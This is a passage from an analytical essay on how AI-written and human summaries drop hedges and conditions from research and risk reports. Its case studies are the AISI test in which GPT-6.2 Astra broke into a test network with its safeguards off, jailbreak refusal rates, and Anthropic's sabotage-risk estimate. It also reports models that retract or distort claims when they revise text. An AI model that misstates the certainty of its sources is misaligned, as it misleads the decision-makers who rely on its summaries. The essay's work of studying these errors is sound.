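| Peters and Chin-Yee | Ten, tested up to March 2025 | Summarise abstracts and articles | Generic or present-tense results, and recommendations |
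| Belem and colleagues | Five, tested in 2026 | Rewrite single findings | More or less certainty than the source |
| Isch and colleagues | Five, from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summarise social science articles | Causal claims without a hedge |
| Liao and colleagues | Twelve, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra | Revise paragraphs | Unsupported qualifications, weakened or retracted claims |

A fair test would have the same models summarise the same sources at the same length, with each instruction tried at each temperature. Higher temperatures, where the output varies, would need several summaries per source. Coders who didn't know the settings would score each claim's scope, causal wording, certainty and conditions, and record errors in both directions. They would also count omitted claims separately, because otherwise an instruction could appear to help by making models leave out the difficult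 ones.

### Errors that cancel out

In Belem and colleagues' paraphrases, the three instructions together reduced the share of findings that sounded more certain than the original from 26.7% to 19.4%, and the share that sounded less certain from 23.9% to 20.7%. The models then overstated certainty about as often as they understated it. About 40% of the findings still differed from the original in certainty, though some of these may be the judge's false alarms.

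Suppose a medical review calls one drug "very likely" to work and another "possibly" effective, and a summary calls both "probably" effective. The errors roughly cancel out, but a patient choosing between the drugs can no longer tell which is more likely to work. Telling the model to hedge more would correct the second claim and make the first one worse. Peters and Chin-Yee's net rates of overgeneralisation have the same weakness, because a summary that is too narrow cancels out one that is too broad.

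### Fields, quotations and second checks

One proposal is to have the model fill in a form before it writes the summary, with separate fields for each number and its event, condition, baseline and deadline. An empty field is easier to notice than a clause missing from a fluent sentence.

There seems to be no published test of whether such a form preserves more conditions than an ordinary prompt. The form would need to beat the prompts in KEEP-Bench, where even the best model lost about one condition in seven. A form could also make an error look more trustworthy. If the condition is 38 pages away from the forecast, the model may write "none" in the field, and a reader may assume that the model checked.

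A simpler proposal is to quote the source sentence beside each summarised claim. Software can verify that the quotation is exact, and the quotation keeps any hedge or condition in that sentence. This doesn't help with conditions stated elsewhere, or with a source that gives the wrong meaning for a number, as the Cambridge press release did with its 0.3%.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense. The instruction would almost certainly improve scores on their own test, which counts present-tense results as errors. But it wouldn't prevent a sentence like "social media use caused anxiety among the students", which is in the past tense but still turns an association into a cause.

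Warnings added to the source have had mixed results. In Isch and colleagues' experiment, a note that the study couldn't establish causation cut GPT-4.1's causal summaries by more than half. But in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, one model wrote slightly more causal headlines for abstracts that stated "correlation does not imply causation" than for abstracts with causal wording. The models in that test were older, and a headline has less room for a caveat than a summary.

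Belem and colleagues propose a second check, in which another program compares each rewrite with the source and rejects those that change its certainty. They report no results for it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 of 100 rewrites are distorted, and the checker catches 30 of them but also rejects 9 of the 60 good ones. Of the 61 that pass, 10 are distorted, so the error rate falls from 40% to 16%. Researchers would have to measure the improvement with a different judge, because the same checker would miss the same errors again.

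The checker must also look specifically for mismatches with the source, because a model that looks for weaknesses in general will find some even when the text matches its source. In another of Liao and colleagues' experiments, models reviewed a paragraph as a peer reviewer would and then revised it to address their own criticisms. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25.3% of the original claims and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.3%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. When asked only to polish the paragraph, all three retracted less than 1%.

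Developers could also train models to preserve the source's level of certainty, either on examples of faithful rewrites or with a penalty for each change. Belem and colleagues suggest both methods but haven't tested them. The penalty would have to apply whether the model raises or lowers the certainty. A model trained against an unreliable judge could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

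Many organisations rely on a person to correct the AI's mistakes. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how a misleading summary affects the memory of someone who has seen the original event. As SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes, participants watched a 25-second animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian. The video had two versions, one with a stop sign at the junction and one with a yield sign. Participants read a summary of the video 24 to 48 hours later and then answered 12 two-choice questions.

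In an analysis of 328 people, 83.6% correctly recalled which sign they had seen in a video after an accurate summary, but only 44.8% did after a misleading one, which is worse than guessing. They otherwise remembered the video well, with 96.6% correctly recalling whether it was day or night.

Suppose the same share of participants in both groups relied on the summary and adopted its sign, while the rest answered from memory. Under this simple model, that share equals the gap between the groups, about 39%, and about 73% of the others answered correctly (0.448 / 0.612).

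According to SmarterArticles, the researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text to name the wrong sign. 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, instead attributes the errors to ChatGPT and Gemini. The models did make serious mistakes of their own in a separate part of the study, where 19 of 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. But the memory result shows the effect of one error the researchers chose, not the effect of a typical AI summary.

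商傳媒 reports that neither knowing AI had written the summary nor having low trust in AI protected people. An expert who approves a summary from memory a week after reading a long document may be similarly vulnerable. However, the experiment involved a road sign and didn't test whether people remembered if a source said "may" or "will". According to the Deccan Herald, earlier research found that people who had received misleading AI summaries or chats also retained less of the true information and were less confident in what they did remember.

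Reviewers can do better if they know to look for errors or can consult the evidence. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident. Actively monitoring the report for errors and watching body-camera footage were largely effective at reducing this impairment.

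A reviewer could check a summary with the source open at the relevant passage, and find the event, condition, baseline and date for each number instead of judging whether the summary "sounds right". These usually have definite answers. Judgements of certainty are less reliable. Belem and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, even with both in front of them.

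## Risk reports written or summarised by AI

A risk report condenses tests, forecasts and expert judgements for decision-makers, and someone often condenses it again into an executive summary or a briefing. At each step the writer, human or AI, can attach a probability to a different claim. An official who reads only the last version may prepare for the wrong danger.

### Where AI already does this work

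The Swedish news site Techkoll labels its article *Open AI:s GPT-6 Astra tog sig in i brittiskt testnätverk* (2026) as written by AI and names the person who reviews it. The article summarises a British government test of how well AI models can attack a computer network.

Organisations that produce risk reports tend to disclose using AI for work that comes before the writing. Anthropic disclosed in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, that staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation software and analyse results. AI therefore helped to produce the findings, but that doesn't mean it wrote the report.

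In January 2025 the UK government said that Redbox, an AI tool for civil servants, helps them summarise policy and prepare briefings. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of US intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material. Neither account identifies a briefing that outsiders could compare with its sources.

In 2023, academic researchers presented two AI tools for working with reports on climate and financial risk. ChatClimate answers questions using the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. ChatReport analyses companies' sustainability reports against recommendations for disclosing climate-related financial risks. Both tools work on finished reports, so they are not evidence that AI drafts IPCC chapters or companies' own disclosures,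 though it may well do so soon.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies both separate how probable an event is from how good the evidence is. The IPCC's guidance to its authors calls the first "likelihood" and gives each term for it a numerical range. It calls the second "confidence" and sets five levels, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and on how far the evidence and experts agree. The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), has its own likelihood terms and bases an analyst's confidence on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

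| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

A 40% chance of a drought is "unlikely" in an American intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. An AI summary that draws on both kinds of report can therefore use "unlikely" in two senses, even if it copies the wording of each source exactly.

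Confidence in an estimate matters most when more evidence may arrive. Suppose one forecaster puts an event at 70% because it happened in 700 of 1,000 comparable cases, and another because it happened in 7 of 10. If the event then happens in three of ten new cases, the first estimate stays at about 70% (703 of 1,010), while the second falls to 50% (10 of 20). Someone who must act today might treat the two forecasts alike, but someone who could wait a month has a good reason to wait in the second case.

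If a summary shortens "likely, low confidence" to "likely", it omits the doubt about the evidence. An experienced reader may even assume high confidence, because the IPCC stated in its 2014 report on climate impacts that findings with a likelihood term have high or very high confidence unless otherwise indicated. Shortening the phrase to "possible" keeps some of the doubt but replaces a probability of at least 66% with almost any probability. "Doubtful" is the worst option because it turns low confidence in the evidence into a low probability of the event.

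In January 2025, the CIA assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. The summary "The CIA thinks a research-related origin more likely" would leave out how weak the agency considered its evidence. "The CIA has little confidence in a research-related origin" would sound as if the agency favoured a natural one.

To prevent such confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This may help people who read the whole report, but it makes it easier for a summariser to copy the sentence with the likelihood and omit the one with the confidence level.

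### How readers understand the terms

Defining a term doesn't ensure that readers use the definition. In a study published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC sentences on members of the public in 24 countries. People took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers were closer to the official ranges when the sentences gave the numbers beside the words.

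Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the ICD 203 terms in 2019. Each of the 924 participants saw the numerical ranges in brackets in the text, in a table that opened with a click, in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, or not at all. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. Average agreement with the standard was 66% with the brackets and 32% with no ranges.

For these readers, at least, a definition one click away was therefore barely more useful than no definition. A link from a summary to its source might help just as little. Both experiments tested likelihood terms, so they don't show how many readers confuse likelihood with confidence.

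### What the AI Security Institute reported

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In late 2026 it tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the models to find.

The opening of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models solved the test "in every completed run" and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and a technical fault stopped the twelfth. A summary that dropped the word "completed" would wrongly count the stopped run as either a success or a failure.

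The same opening includes a warning that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. The abstract of the report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also includes this warning, but not the other two main conditions: nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

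*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists these and other limits from the full report. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models had no internet access. The table's last column is an inference about what would happen if each condition changed.

| Condition in the test | A model's chance against a real company |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Probably lower with them on |
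| Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to the attack | Probably lower with active defenders |
| Extra access at the start | Lower from outside, but less affected if an attacker is already in the network |
| Some protections off and older security updates | Probably lower on a fully protected network |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way |
| No internet access and no human help | Possibly higher with them |

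According to Thesis9, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do. A summary that kept only the first four conditions would leave out AISI's reason to worry.

### How the news retold it

Three headlines gave the time as five hours: Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026), Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The figure comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had repeated the test once more under the same conditions, the new run would have had a 1 in 13 chance of beating the fastest of the first 12.

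Euronews' headline also seems to give both models the same time, although GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. None of the three headlines includes a condition, nor does Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), though Constantin adds "with safeguards off" directly below the headline. All four keep the word "test", so nobody should conclude from them that the models had broken into a real company.

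In *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (2026), the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) contrasted the experts' five months of work with the AI's five hours. Thesis9 points out about such coverage that the experts spent those five months building the test. Nobody measured how long a human attacker would need to pass it, so the comparison has no baseline. But 第一财经 also reported all three main conditions in one paragraph and explained that the test couldn't show whether the models would escape detection on a real network.

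Techkoll's AI-written article did about as well. Its headline has no conditions, but its section on limitations covers the safeguards, the lack of defenders and the setup error. Its clearest mistake is calling the median costs, $168 and $429, averages. A few expensive runs can pull an average far above the median, so a security team that multiplied the median by the number of runs could badly underestimate the total cost. Techkoll attributes the figure to another news site, The Decoder, so its AI may have copied the mistake.

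A result and its most important limit can fit in one sentence. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that an earlier model tested by AISI had solved an attack simulation, "though only on a network with no active defenses in place".

### When a missing condition overstates the danger

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't make success certain even on the same network, where the true rate could be as low as about 74%. For a real company, they are evidence about only part of the attack. Suppose an attacker who uses the public version of a model has a 10% chance of getting past its safeguards. If that works, there is a 50% chance of gaining a foothold in the network, then a 60% chance that no defender stops the attack, and then a 90% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they show how far the conditions could reduce the total:

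0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.027

The test is relevant mainly to the last factor. A briefing that applied "12 out of 12" to real companies would replace a 2.7% chance with near-certainty.

The condition "with safeguards off" matters less when attackers can remove the safeguards themselves, as they can with models that are free to download. 第一财经 reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), citing AISI, puts such models four to six months behind the best ones and expects them to have similar hacking abilities in 2027. In the constructed example, removing the safeguards raises the first factor to 1 and the total to 27%. The condition is therefore reassuring about today's public version of GPT-6.2 Astra but gives little reassurance about next year's downloadable models.

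A summary can also overstate a finding by naming only one of two alternatives. In a post about its upcoming Astra model, OpenAI said that a model can reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. According to Thesis9, AISI's results support the second. A briefing could accurately say that AISI's results support the Critical rating, but it would be wrong to say that AISI has shown that the models can break into many critical systems, because a model can reach the Critical level without that ability.

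In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, but it later concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold. An AI system that combined the two documents could easily present the later conclusion as OpenAI's original view.

Summaries also need to preserve quantities such as "some". 第一财经 reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC judged it possible, or even likely, that the newest models could breach some British companies' networks, given the level of security the agency usually sees. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be above 99.99%. Changing "AI is likely to breach some companies" to "AI is likely to breach your company" therefore makes a different and much more alarming claim, because the original is compatible with a small risk for each company.

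### When a missing condition understates it

OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations," compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The software company Anaconda repeated the figure on its blog as the share of "cyber-jailbreak attempts" that Astra refuses, without mentioning OpenAI's test set.

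The shorter version turns a result about one company's chosen prompts into a claim about attempts in general. Real attackers can use prompts unlike those in the test and reuse the ones that work. Even if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Neither figure is the chance of a successful attack, because an attacker who gets past a refusal may still not get useful help, and OpenAI also monitors accounts.

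Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". The estimate applied to particular models, as deployed at the time, and to one kind of harm. A summary that said "Anthropic considers the risk from its AI very low" would extend the estimate to misuse by criminals, later models and any other harm. It would also omit "but not completely negligible", so readers could think the company had dismissed the risk.

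The AISI case contains two more examples. "GPT-5.6 Sol can't break into the network" would overstate the result, because AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) states, in its sentence on the setup error, that "neither model obtained login credentials". The models had no credentials at the start, but the aim of the test was to gain an administrator's control over part of the network. The sentence may have been meant to describe only the start, but read on its own it seems to cover the whole test, which makes the attack seem much less serious.

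### From the evaluation to the briefing

A finding like AISI's could pass through several versions before it reached a minister or a company's board. The table below uses invented wording.

| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | With safeguards off, no active defenders and extra starting access, the model solved the test in 12 of 12 runs. | Nothing |
| Chapter | With safeguards off, the model solved a hardened test network in every run. | Two conditions and the number of runs are missing |
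| Executive summary | The model can break into hardened company networks. | The last condition is missing, and a test became company networks |
| Briefing | AI can now break into well-protected companies. | One model became AI in general |

Nobody appears to have measured this whole sequence for real risk reports, so the claim that errors build up along it is an inference from the rewriting experiments, in which X-ray findings sounded more certain with each paraphrase. In KEEP-Bench, the test of whether models preserve conditions, the best model kept about 85% of them. As a rough calculation, if every condition had an independent 85% chance of surviving each rewrite, one condition would survive three rewrites 61% of the time (0.85³), and all three of AISI's main conditions would survive them 23% of the time (0.85⁹).

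The 23% is probably too low, because errors aren't independent. Writers often put conditions together in a paragraph on limitations, so a summary tends to keep or drop them as a group. If all three were always kept or dropped together, the figure would be 61%. Later versions can also keep all the conditions if their writers go back to the evaluation instead of shortening the chapter.

Shortening a text once can be enough to remove a hedge. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC was due to warn of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. The headline, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), omits "real prospect", although the article's first sentence includes it. A system that collects only headlines would record the rise as a firm prediction.

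Official sources also vary in how they express likelihood. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) uses graded terms, describing AI as "unlikely" to change hostile actors' basic goals but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient. The headline of the agency's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no likelihood term. A summary could copy that headline accurately and still not tell readers how probable the attacks are.

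### What a report could require

Publishers of risk reports could set rules for every probability or test result that appears in a summary, whoever writes it. The table applies four such rules to the findings above.

| Rule | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Name the proposition | "solved AISI's test network in 12 of 12 runs" | "succeeded 100% of the time" |
| Put the main conditions in the same sentence | "with safeguards off, no active defenders and extra starting access" | "see the section on limitations" |
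| Give the baseline beside a comparison | "failed to refuse 8.5% of test prompts, down from 41%" | "79% fewer failures" |
| Link to the line in the source | A link to the sentence or table with the 12 runs | A link to the whole report |

The rule on conditions needs some judgement, because a sentence can't include every limit in AISI's report. A condition belongs in the sentence if the readers' situation may differ from it in a way that would substantially change the result. For people deciding whether to restrict the public model, the safeguards matter most. A company's security team also needs to know about the missing defenders and the extra access. The details of the simulated network can stay in the linked report.

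A summary should also keep likelihood and confidence together. ICD 203 forbids analysts from combining them in one sentence, but a drafting system could copy both sentences or neither. The experiment by Wintle and colleagues suggests that it helps to put the numerical range in brackets after the term, for example "likely (55–80%)". This is especially useful in a report that combines sources with different scales.

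A link can't replace any of this, because many readers won't follow it. It mainly helps whoever checks the draft. Software could confirm that every figure has a link and that the linked passage contains the same number, but a person or a capable model would still have to check that the number applies to the same event under the same conditions.

### The cost of more careful summaries

These rules make summaries longer. "GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in all 12 runs" has 12 words. Adding "With its safeguards off, no defenders and more starting access than intended" doubles that. In a report with 200 findings, similar additions would come to 2,400 words, or about five pages. An official with ten minutes to read it might then skip the findings at the end, and missing a danger entirely can be worse than reading about it without one of its conditions.

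Conditions also make sentences longer and harder to read. If every sentence begins with "under test conditions", readers will stop noticing the phrase, even in the one place where it changes the decision. Models might make this worse. GPT-6 Astra added many redundant qualifications when Liao and colleagues asked it to prepare papers for peer review, and a rule that rewarded conditions could encourage the same habit in risk reports. Limiting each finding to two or three conditions would help, but it would sometimes exclude one that matters.

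A more basic objection is that people make these mistakes without AI. Human editors have long written headlines that leave out conditions, and AISI's own title omits the fact that the safeguards were off. In this small set of examples, the article labelled as AI-written included all three main conditions. These examples are a good reason to apply the rules to human drafters too, but they don't show that AI is more careful, because an article has far more room for conditions than a headline. A fair comparison would give people and models the same technical report and word limit, then count the conditions each kept.
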